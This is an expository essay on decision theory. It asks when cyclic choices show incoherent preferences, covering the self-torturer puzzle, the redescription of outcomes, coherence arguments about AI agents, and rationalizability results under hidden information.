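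She will make the same three choices however often the observer repeats the offers, so repetition would make her look more irrational. An experimenter could remove the signal by choosing at random which restaurant to close and telling her that the choice was random. She would then learn nothing from the menu. If she had no other information, she would be indifferent, and even a small fee would stop her from switching.

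The economist Amartya Sen gave a similar example. A man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea when the alternative is to go home, but he goes home if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about his host from the offer. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

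Reversals like these can also happen when no information is missing. Another of Sen's examples is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one, but she takes the medium one if there is also a large slice. She knows everything about the cake. She wants to avoid looking greedy, and which slice looks greedy depends on the others. So the menu changes the utility of a slice, while her beliefs stay the same. We could tell the two cases apart by giving people more information in advance. A man who already knew about his host's habits would learn nothing from the offer of cocaine, whereas more facts about the cake would make no difference to the guest.

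### The self-torturer

It is less clear whether missing information can explain a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), he imagines a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1000, and each step up adds too little current for him to feel the difference. Once a week he can stay where he is or move up one setting and receive $10,000. He can never move down permanently, but each week he may try out other settings for free before the dial returns to its previous position.

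He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always has a reason to take the money. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and at 1000 he would gladly give back all $10 million to return to 0. So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, but he also prefers 0 to 1000.

The coffee drinker who couldn't taste one extra grain of sugar was indifferent between neighbouring cups. Quinn's man would also be indifferent between neighbouring settings without the $10,000, which turns each tie into a strict preference. Savage's test adds a small bonus to break ties, so it would do the same for the coffee drinker and could give her a strict cycle too.

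The explanation that worked for the diner doesn't work here, because the man can try the settings beforehand, without waiting to learn what they are like, and his tastes stay the same. Let U(n) be the value to him of ending at setting n with the money he has earned by then. U(1000) − U(0) is the sum of the thousand differences in U between neighbouring settings, so if the whole climb makes him worse off, at least one step must also make him worse off.

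This is true even if he doesn't know how much the settings hurt. He would still have an expected value for each setting, and those would add up in the same way. So ignorance alone can't give him these preferences. To have them, he has to count the extra pain of each step as little or nothing, and the pain of a thousand steps as terrible.

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's case doesn't show that standard theories of rationality need revising. Tenenbaum and Raffman set out this argument in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* before criticizing it. Suppose the man tries the settings many times in different orders, describes each experience as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on, and then gets a report of how often he used each description at each setting. Since he describes the lowest and highest settings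 differently, the frequencies must change somewhere in between. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. That difference is evidence that the second setting hurts more, so he should expect more pain there and give the two settings different utilities.

On this view, the pain level is a hidden state, and a single trial is a noisy observation that can't distinguish one level from the next. He would need roughly 65,000 trials of each setting to tell 3.7% from 4% by ordinary statistical standards, so a week of experimenting would not reveal the difference, and he could easily mistake a very small harm for no harm.

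A more recent argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on descriptions of pain. In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) considers a machine with levels from 0 to 1000 and a victim who can't distinguish neighbouring levels. Elga compares two lotteries with 1,000 tickets each. In the first, each ticket gives the level that matches its number, from 1 to 1000. In the second, every ticket gives one level less, from 0 to 999.

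If no single step makes the victim worse off, then the first lottery leaves him no worse off than the second whichever ticket comes up, so choosing it for him seems permissible. But both lotteries give the same chances of levels 1 to 999. The only difference is that the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of level 1000, while the second has the same chance of level 0, so the first is clearly worse. Elga concludes that either some step makes the victim worse off, or an act can be impermissible even when it is guaranteed to leave him no worse off.

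We can add Quinn's money to the example. The self-torturer prefers the first lottery when he compares them ticket by ticket, because every ticket brings him another $10,000 and no pain he can notice. He prefers the second when he compares the chances of each outcome. To keep his preferences, he has to give up one of these ways of comparing lotteries, and both are hard to give up.

### Whether the cycle is in the preferences

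Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer's preferences really are cyclic and may not be irrational. They doubt that the frequencies measure what he cares about, because he may care only about how he feels now. He may feel no difference between two settings now, even if he would describe them differently on other occasions.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also give an example that doesn't depend on perception. Many smokers would enjoy the next cigarette more than they would mind its tiny risk, but think no amount of smoking is worth cancer. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing the disease. Looking more closely won't reveal a point at which the next cigarette becomes too harmful, because every choice is the same. Under standard theory, a rational smoker with stable preferences would then smoke every cigarette or none, but Tenenbaum and Raffman think it can be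 rational to smoke a few and quit.

Suppose each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer, so that smoking 200,000 of them brings the chance to about 86%. Suppose also that an 86% chance of cancer outweighs the pleasure of all 200,000. If the pleasures simply add up, the expected harm of one cigarette is more than twice its pleasure, and under standard theory a smoker should refuse the first. A smoker who knows these odds and still wants each next cigarette isn't missing any information about the world. Either she is misjudging small risks or she doesn't value cigarettes and health additively.

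The self-torturer's puzzle also doesn't require steps that he can't feel. Most people would accept a slight increase in pain for a large sum, and Tenenbaum and Raffman raise the payment to $100,000 a step. Arntzenius and McCarthy reply that each payment is worth less to him as he gets richer, so at some point even a slight increase in pain will outweigh it. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that by the time he reaches that point, he may already wish he had never started. But if he has a utility function, his total utility has to start falling before it can drop below where it began, so he would reach that point first. Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer therefore works only if we already accept that he has no utility function.

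Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, gives a possible utility function for this case. In his model, each payment adds 5 to the self-torturer's utility, while the total disutility of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. Moving from setting 9 to 10 adds about 4.4 to that disutility, which is less than she gains from the payment, but moving from 10 to 11 adds about 5.8. She should therefore stop at 10, and if she goes on to 16, she will wish she had never begun.

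Real preferences are less exact, so Elson thinks the best setting is vague. He compares the puzzle to the sorites paradox, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap. It seems incredible that any particular setting could be the place to stop, but it doesn't follow that she should never stop. On one theory of vagueness, there is an exact best setting but she can't know which it is, so she is missing information about her own preferences rather than about the device. On the other main theory, there is no exact best setting to know, and she may stop anywhere in the vague region.

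Elson assumes in his model that she can feel the steps. He admits that truly imperceptible steps are a problem for every view, since pain is bad only because of how it feels.

The most persuasive case for cyclic preferences involves a single choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the self-torturer's pain at some setting where the self-torturer ought to have stopped. Researchers offer Barry $100,000 for a single injection, with no more to follow, that will make his pain imperceptibly worse. It seems obvious that he may accept. But if the self-torturer refuses the same trade because the extra pain isn't worth the money, Barry should refuse it too.

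White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, agrees that the self-torturer may take any one of the steps if it is offered alone, but still goes wrong by taking all of them. Quinn's solution was for the self-torturer to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. White objects that this can't explain what is wrong with a self-torturer who never makes a plan and ends up at setting 1000. He proposes judging the self-torturer's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to make, whether or not he made them.

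If Barry may accept and the self-torturer must stop, then whether a step is acceptable depends on the series it belongs to as well as on the pain and money at the two settings. No utility function over settings alone can represent that. Anyone who attributes the problem to perception has to say that at some level of pain, Barry should turn down $100,000 to avoid a change he can't feel.

Showing the self-torturer the full statistical record would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove his uncertainty about how the settings differ. If he would then refuse some step even when it was offered alone, his earlier preferences were a mistake about small differences in pain. If he would still accept every step offered alone, and would still give up the whole fortune to return to 0, missing information about the pain could no longer explain the cycle.

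## What the preferences are taken to be about

Missing information can't explain every cycle, but an agent's defender can also try describing the outcomes in more detail. Sen's guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so she takes the small slice over the medium one when those are the only two, but the medium slice when there is also a large one. These choices conflict if "a medium slice" is a single outcome. Changing only the description of her options removes the conflict. If "the medium slice when it is the largest" and "the medium slice when there is a larger one" are two outcomes, she can rank the first below the small slice and the second above it.

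Including the menu in the description of each option can remove any observed cycle. Suppose the diner picks B over A, C over B and A over C. Her first choice is then between "B when A is the alternative" and "A when B is the alternative", and the other two choices involve four further outcomes. No outcome appears in more than one choice, so her choices cannot contradict each other. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) describes this as a defensive strategy and examines how it performs against Sen's examples and two well-known paradoxes in which people's choices between gambles violate expected utility theory.

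Since the strategy always works, the observer has to decide how much redescription to allow before a cycle can count as evidence of anything.

### States and trajectories

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a strongly optimized agent will look coherent to us, because incoherent agents waste things they value and optimization removes waste. Ngo points out that the standard axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment, between lotteries over mutually exclusive outcomes, while Yudkowsky's argument is about behaviour we observe over time. To apply the axioms to that behaviour, we have to define the outcomes, and Ngo gives two possible definitions.

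Under the first, an outcome is a world-state, a snapshot of the universe at an instant. The agent is coherent if we can give each state a fixed value r(s) so that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where the utility of a state also includes what the agent can do from there:

V(s) = r(s) + the expected V of the next state under the best available action

Under the second interpretation, an outcome is a world-trajectory, meaning the whole course of the universe. Only one trajectory ever happens, and the agent's later choices may depend on its past in any way.

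Ngo compares the two using a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. She is back where she started with $150 less. If she could have stayed in any of the cities, her trip is incoherent under the first definition. To see why, suppose each day in a city has a fixed value to her. She could have stopped in the city she values most on her route when she first reached it, or never left if that city is San Francisco. Every later day would have been worth at least as much to her as the day she actually had, and she would have saved the remaining fares.

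Under the second definition, the trip shows only that she assigns more utility to trajectories in which she travels in a circle than to her other available trajectories, as a tourist might.

Ngo doubts the first definition because it excludes ordinary goals. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether you have succeeded, since the records of earlier years may be lost or false. Ngo credits the AI researcher Rohin Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. She would not be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. Both goals concern trajectories, and no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states instead.

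The first definition also has a problem because the traveller herself changes. When she gets back to San Francisco, she is slightly older and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, she is in a new state, so her choices never returned her to the start. We usually ignore such differences in everyday life. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing the first offer. But the axioms allow an agent to care a great deal about that memory.

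Ngo concludes that the first definition has content only if we group states by the features that people consider important, and that the standard theorems don't require this. He would rather drop formal coherence as a way of predicting behaviour and talk about how goal-directed an agent is, which is openly a matter of judgment. He later added a note that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he stood by the general argument.

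### A utility function for any behaviour

Ngo's post grew out of Shah's argument that any behaviour maximizes the expected value of some utility function. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the research group AI Impacts makes the same point by saying that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

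We can write down such a function for any rule that fixes one action for every history, including "go round the three cities forever and pay each time". The utility of a complete history is the number of steps at which the agent's action matched the rule. An agent that always follows the rule gets the highest possible score, and it loses a point each time it departs from the rule. The agent is never indifferent, so Savage's test with small bonuses would not expose it. Accepting a bonus would mean departing from the rule, and no bonus could make up for the lost point.

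In a more familiar example, also from AI Impacts, an airline might boast that it has money-pumped a customer whose flights brought her back to where she began. She wouldn't be worried, because she wanted the trip.

One reply to Shah, which Wentworth and Lorell also make, is that coherence is a claim about utility over some specified thing, such as the final state. The strength of the claim then depends on what we specify. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) work out several cases in order of strictness. They start by applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) to lotteries over trajectories. With these axioms alone, an agent can rank the trajectories in any order. For example, it might prefer to go on to Berkeley if it reached San Jose by train, but to turn back if it came by bus.

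They then add a memorylessness axiom. If two possible futures start from the same state, the agent ranks them in the same way whatever path brought it there. Each transition then needs only two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows:

u(first transition, then the rest) = r + m × u(the rest)

A stronger axiom, additivity, reduces this to the ordinary sum of rewards in a Markov decision process. An even stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, makes the agent care only about where a trajectory starts and ends. Utility is then the difference between the values of a function of states, called a potential, at the start and end states.

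For the traveller, these restrictions have different consequences:

| Restriction on preferences over trajectories | Form of the utility | Can a paid round trip be her best choice? |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the four axioms | One number for each trajectory | Yes |
| Memorylessness | A reward and a multiplier for each transition | Yes |
| Additivity | A sum of rewards for transitions | Yes, if she enjoys the rides more than she minds the fares |
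| Path-obliviousness | Potential of the end minus potential of the start | No, if she could have stayed at home |

In the last row, a round trip with no fare has zero utility, the same as staying at home, so any fare makes it worse. A paid cycle is therefore evidence against a particular kind of goal. But the observer still has to rule out a change in her beliefs. For example, she may have gone to San Jose for a job and learned on arrival that somebody else had got it.

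### The argument over whole histories

In the comments on nostalgebraist's post about preference orderings, one reader argued that preferences should be about whole histories, which specify every detail of the world's past and future. On this view, anything coarser is a convenient approximation, and someone who prefers one state to another today need not have the same preference tomorrow. An agent that happily goes from A to B to C and back to A, paying every time, just likes that history, and its preferences need not contain a cycle.

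nostalgebraist objected that several famous arguments would then make no sense. Money pumps are one example. Another is the diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets, made at different times, that together guarantee a loss. Both involve an agent that makes several decisions in a row with preferences that stay the same or change only in a specified way. If decision theory were really about complete histories, everyone would have dismissed these arguments as category mistakes.

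He also argued that the theory would not apply to real decisions, because nobody ever chooses between two complete histories of the rest of her life. If someone had to, she would work out her preference from how she felt about the particular events in each, so her actual preferences are about those events. He further argued that hardly anything would count as irrational. An agent could want something completely different at every moment and still meet the theory's requirements, because the theory represents each history only by a label such as "A", which leaves out what happens in it.

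The reader replied that a person can have preferences about whole histories and be indifferent to almost everything in them. If she doesn't care what the universe was like five billion years ago, histories that differ only in that respect have the same utility for her, and we can treat them as one outcome. These indifferences give the theory its content, and the reader gave an example to show that they are enough to make it testable.

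Suppose a man likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and he pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. He keeps paying to switch back and forth, but each swap gets him the shirt he wants that day. His preferences contain no cycle, because they are about which shirt he wears on which day.

Now suppose that for next Monday he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. He has a ticket for a red shirt on Monday. He swaps it for a yellow ticket, swaps that for a green one, and then pays $1 to get a red ticket again. If he cares only about Monday's shirt and his money, his preferences require

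u(red, $1 poorer) > u(green) > u(yellow) > u(red),

and since he prefers more money to less, no utility function over shirts and money can satisfy this. Paying for the shirt swaps every week was harmless because each swap changed what he wore on a different day. All three ticket trades concern the same Monday.

The example assumes that he doesn't care about the trades themselves. If he enjoys swapping tickets, the history with three swaps is a different outcome from the history with none. The reader thought this assumption was safe for people. Even if an agent loves going round the cycle, we could offer it tickets that determine how many times it will go round next month, and look for a cycle in those choices instead.

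The tickets don't rule out missing information, though. If he sees a forecast of heavy rain after making the first trade but before making the second, he could have a good reason to want a different shirt. The observer needs all three trades to concern the same later event, with no relevant news arriving between them.

### Which differences count

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome argues that we should treat outcomes as different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

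John Broome's example is a man called Maurice, whose choices form a cycle. Offered a trip to Rome or a mountaineering trip in the Alps, Maurice chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Offered Rome or staying at home, he stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. But offered the Alps or staying at home, he goes to the Alps, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

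Maurice can defend himself by saying that he has two ways of staying at home, one after turning down Rome (H₁) and one after turning down the Alps (H₂). From best to worst, he then ranks H₁, Rome, the Alps, H₂, with no cycle. If cowardice is a good reason to prefer H₁ to H₂, Broome's rule allows him to count them as different options. If it isn't, he ought to be indifferent between them, and the cycle returns, because he prefers H₁ to Rome, Rome to the Alps, and the Alps to H₂, which should be as good as H₁.

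If the traveller loved train journeys, that would justify treating the round trip as different from a day at home, but a few seconds' difference in her age would not.

One objection is that nobody can apply this rule without first deciding which preferences are rational. If, as David Hume thought, reason places no limits on what we want for its own sake, then any difference can be a ground for preference and the rule excludes nothing. Broome accepts this consequence. He thinks that transitivity has no force unless rationality requires us to be indifferent between some options. Sen reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without looking outside them.

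An observer also can't learn from Maurice's choices whether he prefers H₁ to H₂, as his defence requires, because nobody can offer him that choice. If he is choosing between Rome and home, staying at home is H₁, because he can't turn down the Alps when they aren't on offer. The observer would have to ask him about this preference or infer it from his other preferences by assuming transitivity, which is what the observer set out to test.

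Detailed outcomes also make models harder to use. Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the ordinary expected utility rule and put constraints on the utility function, so that outcomes include, for example, an agent's regret. He notes that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call this "utterly unpractical" for models of regret, and concedes that they may be right. For some purposes, it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule for combining utilities with probabilities.

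### Preferences when the agent cannot see the state

What we count as an outcome matters even more when the agent, unlike the traveller, can't see which state it is in. Researchers usually leave an agent's memories out of the state in a POMDP, but Ngo argues that we have to include them when judging coherence. Otherwise, an agent that leaves a good state for a bad one to learn something and then returns would count as having gone round a cycle for nothing. If the outcome includes what the agent knows, it has returned with information it didn't have before. Similarly, a diner who pays for a taxi past a restaurant to look at the queue and then goes home has learned how long the queue is.

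An agent with hidden states also can't choose a history directly. It chooses a policy, and the policy and the environment together produce a probability distribution over histories. Colaço Carr and colleagues make these distributions the objects of preference in a model they call the Direct Preference Process. They designed it for systems that learn from people's comparisons, where the usual theory assumes that some reward function lies behind the comparisons. It has these parts:

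- a finite set of observations and a finite set of actions;
- a finite number of steps, T;
- an environment, which gives the probability of each observation after any history and action;
- a preference relation ⪯ on probability distributions over trajectories, where a trajectory is a history of full length T and A ⪯ B means that B is at least as desirable as A.

The model has no separate set of states, and the next observation may depend on the entire history, which makes it more general than a POMDP in one respect. But the trajectories contain only observations and actions, so the agent can have preferences about a hidden fact only through what it observes. For example, a diner can care whether her meal tasted good, but within the model she can't prefer one cook to another if both would give her exactly the same experiences.

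A policy is optimal if, after every attainable history, it leads to a distribution at least as desirable as the one any other policy would lead to. A history is attainable if it has positive probability under some policy, so the requirement also covers histories that the optimal policy would never produce, such as those that follow a mistake.

Colaço Carr and colleagues first ask when a reward function can express the preferences, meaning that A ⪯ B holds exactly when B has at least as high an expected total reward as A. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this requires four conditions, and together they are enough. The relation must be complete and transitive. It must be convex, which means that for any third distribution C and any α strictly between 0 and 1,

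A ⪯ B if and only if αA + (1 − α)C ⪯ αB + (1 − α)C.

It must also satisfy interpolation, which means that if B lies between A and C in desirability, some mixture of A and C is exactly as desirable as B. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call these last two conditions independence and continuity.

Because the reward may depend on the whole history so far, this restricts behaviour only weakly. The reward could be 1 each time the agent follows some fixed rule, so Shah's argument still applies.

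### When a complete and transitive ordering is not enough

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an agent without cyclic preferences can lack a best policy, even when everything is finite. In their example, the agent takes two steps and has two actions, which we can call "drink" and "abstain". There are two possible observations, which we can call a green light and a red light. The light starts green, and after each action it is green or red with equal probability, whatever the agent does.

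The agent judges each distribution by the expected number of drinks. Usually it wants this number to be as low as possible. But if a distribution makes the agent certain to abstain first and then see green, the agent wants the number to be as high as possible. This gives every distribution a score, so the ordering is complete and transitive.

At the start, no policy can guarantee a green light, so the best plan is never to drink. If the agent abstains and the light turns green, that part of the history is then certain, and drinking is worth 1 while abstaining is worth 0. No policy is optimal at both points, because the best plan at the start requires abstaining after a green light, even though drinking is then the best choice.

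The agent planned to abstain but drank when it saw the green light. It had known all along that the light might turn green, and seeing it gave the agent no information about what a drink would be like. An observer might mistake the change for learning, but an agent that maximizes the expected value of a fixed utility function, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, would already have allowed for each possible signal in its plan.

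An observer could check whether news explains a cycle by asking the diner, before the week starts, what she would choose after each tip she might hear. If changes in her beliefs fully explain the cycle, she should follow that plan except where she is indifferent. If she doesn't, either something else has changed, such as her tastes, or she has heard something the plan didn't cover.

The agent in the counterexample goes wrong because its preferences violate a condition that Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency. For any C, and any α strictly between 0 and 1,

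if A ⪯ B, then αA + (1 − α)C ⪯ αB + (1 − α)C.

Consistency is weaker than convexity, which also requires the converse. Suppose the agent abstains, sees green, and then either drinks or abstains. Of these two trajectories, it prefers the one with the drink. But if both are mixed with the same chance of seeing red and abstaining, it prefers the mixture without the drink.

Their main theorem guarantees an optimal policy when the preferences are complete, transitive and consistent. It has these hypotheses:

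- The sets of observations and actions are finite and not empty, and the number of steps is finite.
- The preferences satisfy the three conditions on distributions over attainable trajectories. Preferences about trajectories that can't occur in the environment don't matter.
- The policy may use the entire history.

There is then an optimal policy that never randomizes. The theorem also shows that a policy is optimal if, after every attainable history, following it is at least as desirable as taking any single action and following the policy from then on.

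The proof works backwards from the last step, where there is nothing left to choose. One step earlier, each action leads to a mixture of histories for which we already know the best continuation. Consistency ensures that the best continuation of each history also gives the best mixture. The agent then picks the best action, which exists because there are finitely many actions and the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

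The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. An agent with a strict cycle among some distributions may still have an optimal policy if another available distribution is better than everything in the cycle. Likewise, the diner who judges by majority rule would have a best choice if a fourth restaurant beat the other three.

An optimal policy doesn't require a reward function either. Suppose a diner cares first about avoiding food poisoning, and considers taste only when the risks are equal. She prefers a safe, tasty meal to a safe, dull one, and a safe, dull one to certain poisoning. Interpolation would require some mixture of the tasty meal and poisoning to be exactly as good to her as the dull meal. But any chance of poisoning makes the mixture worse than the dull meal, and with no chance of poisoning it is better. Her preferences are complete, transitive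 and consistent, so the theorem gives her an optimal policy even though no reward function expresses them. Failing to find a reward function that fits an agent therefore doesn't show that the agent's preferences are cyclic.

### How much the agent has to remember

An agent that can't store its whole history may be unable to follow any optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider agents that keep only some feature of the past, such as the latest observation. If the preferences meet the theorem's conditions, such an agent can follow an optimal policy exactly when all attainable histories of the same length with the same feature share at least one optimal action.

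The diner who watches for queues fails this test if she remembers only the current evening, because her best response to tonight's queue depends on what she saw yesterday. Her belief would be enough to guide her, partly because her reward depends on the meal and the cook, not on how she chose the restaurant. An agent with preferences over whole histories may need to remember more than its belief about the state. The traveller who wants to complete a circle must know which cities she has visited, even if she is certain where she is. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that without memorylessness, the best decision may depend on the entire past trajectory.

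Colaço Carr and colleagues give conditions under which a feature of an agent's history is enough to describe its situation. Histories of the same length with the same feature must give the same probabilities for the next observation after each action, and must lead to the same new feature. A correctly calculated belief in a POMDP meets this condition. The agent's preferences must also depend only on how often it takes each action at each value of the feature, perhaps with some times counting for more than others, and must rank these frequencies in a complete, transitive and consistent way. So an observer who treats an agent's belief as a full account of its situation must make assumptions about the agent's preferences as well as its observations.

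### What behaviour cannot identify

Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revealed Information* why an observer can't infer both an agent's utility function and its information from its choices without further restrictions. They consider an analyst who knows how often a judge grants bail, but not how often the judge grants it to defendants who would reoffend. The analyst wants to know whether the judge could have been responding optimally to some information about that risk.

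If the analyst may choose both the judge's utility function and his prior belief, any pattern of decisions can be explained as optimal, because the analyst can choose them so that the judge is indifferent between all the decisions he actually makes. Doval and colleagues therefore fix the utility function and ask which prior beliefs could fit the choices. This test can rule out some behaviour.

Charging the diner a fee would reveal such indifference, but it would not rule out a utility function that rewards her for following her own rule even when she has to pay. A cycle is evidence of incoherent preferences only if the observer both rules out indifference and restricts what counts as an outcome.

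Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes the agent's mistakes and biases. An observer sees at most the policy, and many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same policy.

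Suppose the diner's policy is to choose B over A, C over B and A over C. She may be a perfect planner whose reward is 1 whenever she makes one of these choices and 0 otherwise. She may be a perfectly bad planner, who always does the worst thing for herself, with the opposite reward. Or she may want nothing and make these choices automatically, regardless of reward. The three explanations make the same predictions in every situation, so we can't tell them apart by watching her for longer or learning what she would have done with other menus.

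Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these three, even if they seem contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each of the three needs little more than a description of the policy itself, so its complexity is within a small constant of the simplest explanation's. A realistic account of the diner, with ordinary tastes and human biases, is likely to need a longer program.

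Some researchers conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about what the agent values or how it reasons, and that these can't be derived from its behaviour. People do this constantly when they interpret each other, for example by assuming that someone who winces is in pain and would rather not be. Assuming a particular utility function is a strong assumption of this kind. If the observer can justify it, there are some sequences of choices that missing information can't explain.

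## When no information could explain a sequence of choices

Suppose the observer of the diner's cycle knows what each cook's meals are worth to her, and then learns that the company has stopped using the state 2 rota. B was better than A only in that state. In each of the other two, a meal at A is worth 1 more to her than a meal at B. Whatever she had heard by Monday evening, she should have expected a better meal at A. If her choice affected only that one meal, no information can explain why she went to B, so none can explain the cycle.

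This case is easy because A is better than B in every remaining state. De Oliveira and Lamba give a criterion that also covers harder cases, in which the agent makes several choices while news is still arriving. The observer again knows only the agent's utility function and her actions. A sequence of actions is rationalizable if, for some prior and some flow of signals, an agent who maximizes expected utility would choose it with positive probability. The criterion works for any finite number of states, actions and periods, so it covers a week of restaurant visits or a series of swaps with fees.

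The agent gets her first signal before she first acts, and that signal could move her beliefs from almost any prior to almost any other. The prior therefore doesn't affect which sequences of choices are rationalizable, as long as it gives every hidden state some probability.

### A single choice

Suppose two restaurants share one good cook, and a diner doesn't know where he is working tonight. A meal is worth 10 to her at the restaurant where he is working and 0 at the other. A café serves meals worth 4 to her.

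The café is never her best choice, even though neither restaurant beats it in both states. If b is the probability that the cook is at the first restaurant, the restaurants are worth 10b and 10(1 − b) to her, so at least one is worth 5 or more. She could also toss a coin to choose between them, which is worth 5 on average wherever the cook is. If the café's meals were worth 6, no lottery over the restaurants would beat the café in both states, and the café would be her best choice whenever b was between 0.4 and 0.6.

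The general result is the Wald–Pearce lemma. An option is optimal under some belief about the hidden state unless another option, or a lottery over options, does strictly better in every state.

One direction of the lemma is obvious, because a lottery that does better than the café in every state also does better on average, whatever the diner believes. The other direction is more surprising. If the café is never optimal, the diner has a better option for every belief, but which option is better can depend on the belief. She should go to the first restaurant when b is high and to the second when b is low. The lemma guarantees that a single lottery is better than the café for all beliefs.

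To see why, imagine a game in which the diner picks a lottery α over her options and an opponent picks the belief q. Her score is the amount by which she expects to do better than at the café, which we can call a. By the min-max theorem for such games, the score is the same whoever has to move first:

min over q of max over α of E_q[u(α, ω) − u(a, ω)] = max over α of min over q of E_q[u(α, ω) − u(a, ω)]

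If the opponent moves first, he sets b at 1/2, and the diner can get at most 5 − 4 = 1. If she moves first, she picks the coin toss and also gets 1. A positive score on the left means the café is not optimal for any belief, and a positive score on the right means one lottery beats the café in every state.

### Why a sequence can look bad in every state

An observer might treat a sequence of choices as a single choice. De Oliveira and Lamba call a sequence apparently dominated if another sequence, or a lottery over sequences, does strictly better in every hidden state.

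A sequence that is not apparently dominated is always rationalizable. By the Wald–Pearce lemma, there is some belief under which no fixed plan does better, so an agent who starts with that belief and never learns anything can follow the sequence. The diner's original cycle, with all three rotas in use, is not apparently dominated. If she thinks the rotas are equally likely, going to B, then C, then A is as good as any other plan. This explanation makes her indifferent between the plans, whereas the tips she heard in the earlier version gave her strict reasons for the same choices.

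Apparent dominance doesn't prove that a sequence is irrational, though. The payoffs of the CEO who invested in a project and then pulled back show why:

| Conditions | Never invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Her sequence is apparently dominated, although bad news after the first round could justify it. She invested because she might have gone on to earn 2. That payoff is in the third column, which the comparison between the first two columns leaves out.

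### Deviation rules and true dominance

To allow for what the agent might have done later, de Oliveira and Lamba look for advice that would have helped her whatever she knew. Such advice is a deviation rule D, which replaces each sequence of actions she might have chosen with another sequence or a lottery over sequences.

She has to be able to follow the advice as she goes along, so the rule must be adapted, meaning that its instructions for the first t periods depend only on what she would have done in those periods. "If you were going to invest and then pull back, don't invest" is not adapted, because when she decides about the first round, she doesn't yet know whether she will pull back. If an adapted rule keeps her out of the first round so that she never invests and then pulls back, it must also keep her from investing twice.

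A deviation rule D dominates a sequence **a** if it meets two conditions, where the utility of a lottery is its expected utility:

- u(D(**a**), ω) > u(**a**, ω) in every hidden state ω;
- u(D(**b**), ω) ≥ u(**b**, ω) for every sequence **b** and every hidden state ω.

A sequence is truly dominated if some deviation rule dominates it. De Oliveira and Lamba's main theorem is that a sequence is rationalizable exactly when it is not truly dominated.

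No rule dominates the CEO's sequence. Investing twice under good conditions earns 2, the highest payoff in the table, so a rule that makes nothing worse must keep both investments there. Because the rule is adapted, it must then keep the first investment whenever she would have made it. Under bad conditions, the only options left are pulling back, which she was already doing, and investing again, which is worse.

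For the diner whose company has dropped the rota in state 2, a suitable rule is to go to A on Monday if she was about to go to B, and to leave her plans for the other days unchanged. She can follow this rule on Monday without knowing what she will do on Tuesday. Under either remaining rota, it adds 1 to the value of any week that would have begun at B and changes no other week, so her cycle is truly dominated.

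### Why one rule is enough

An observer can show that a sequence of choices is rationalizable by giving one prior and one flow of signals that would produce it. To show from the definition alone that it is not rationalizable, he would have to rule out every prior and flow of signals. The theorem lets him rule them all out with a single deviation rule.

A sequence is not rationalizable if some rule dominates it. Suppose an agent, whatever her information, has a strategy that sometimes leads her to choose the sequence. Before each action, she can work out which action she would take under her strategy, apply the rule to it, and take the resulting action instead. She ends up strictly better off whenever she would have chosen the dominated sequence, and no worse off otherwise, so her original strategy was not optimal.

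The proof in the other direction begins by replacing everything the agent learns with a recommendation to do what she would have done after learning it. If her strategy was optimal with the full information, following the recommendations is optimal too, because anything she can do in response to a recommendation she could also have done with the full information. Economists call this the obedience principle. The observer therefore only has to consider signals that are recommendations, and any way of disobeying them is a deviation rule.

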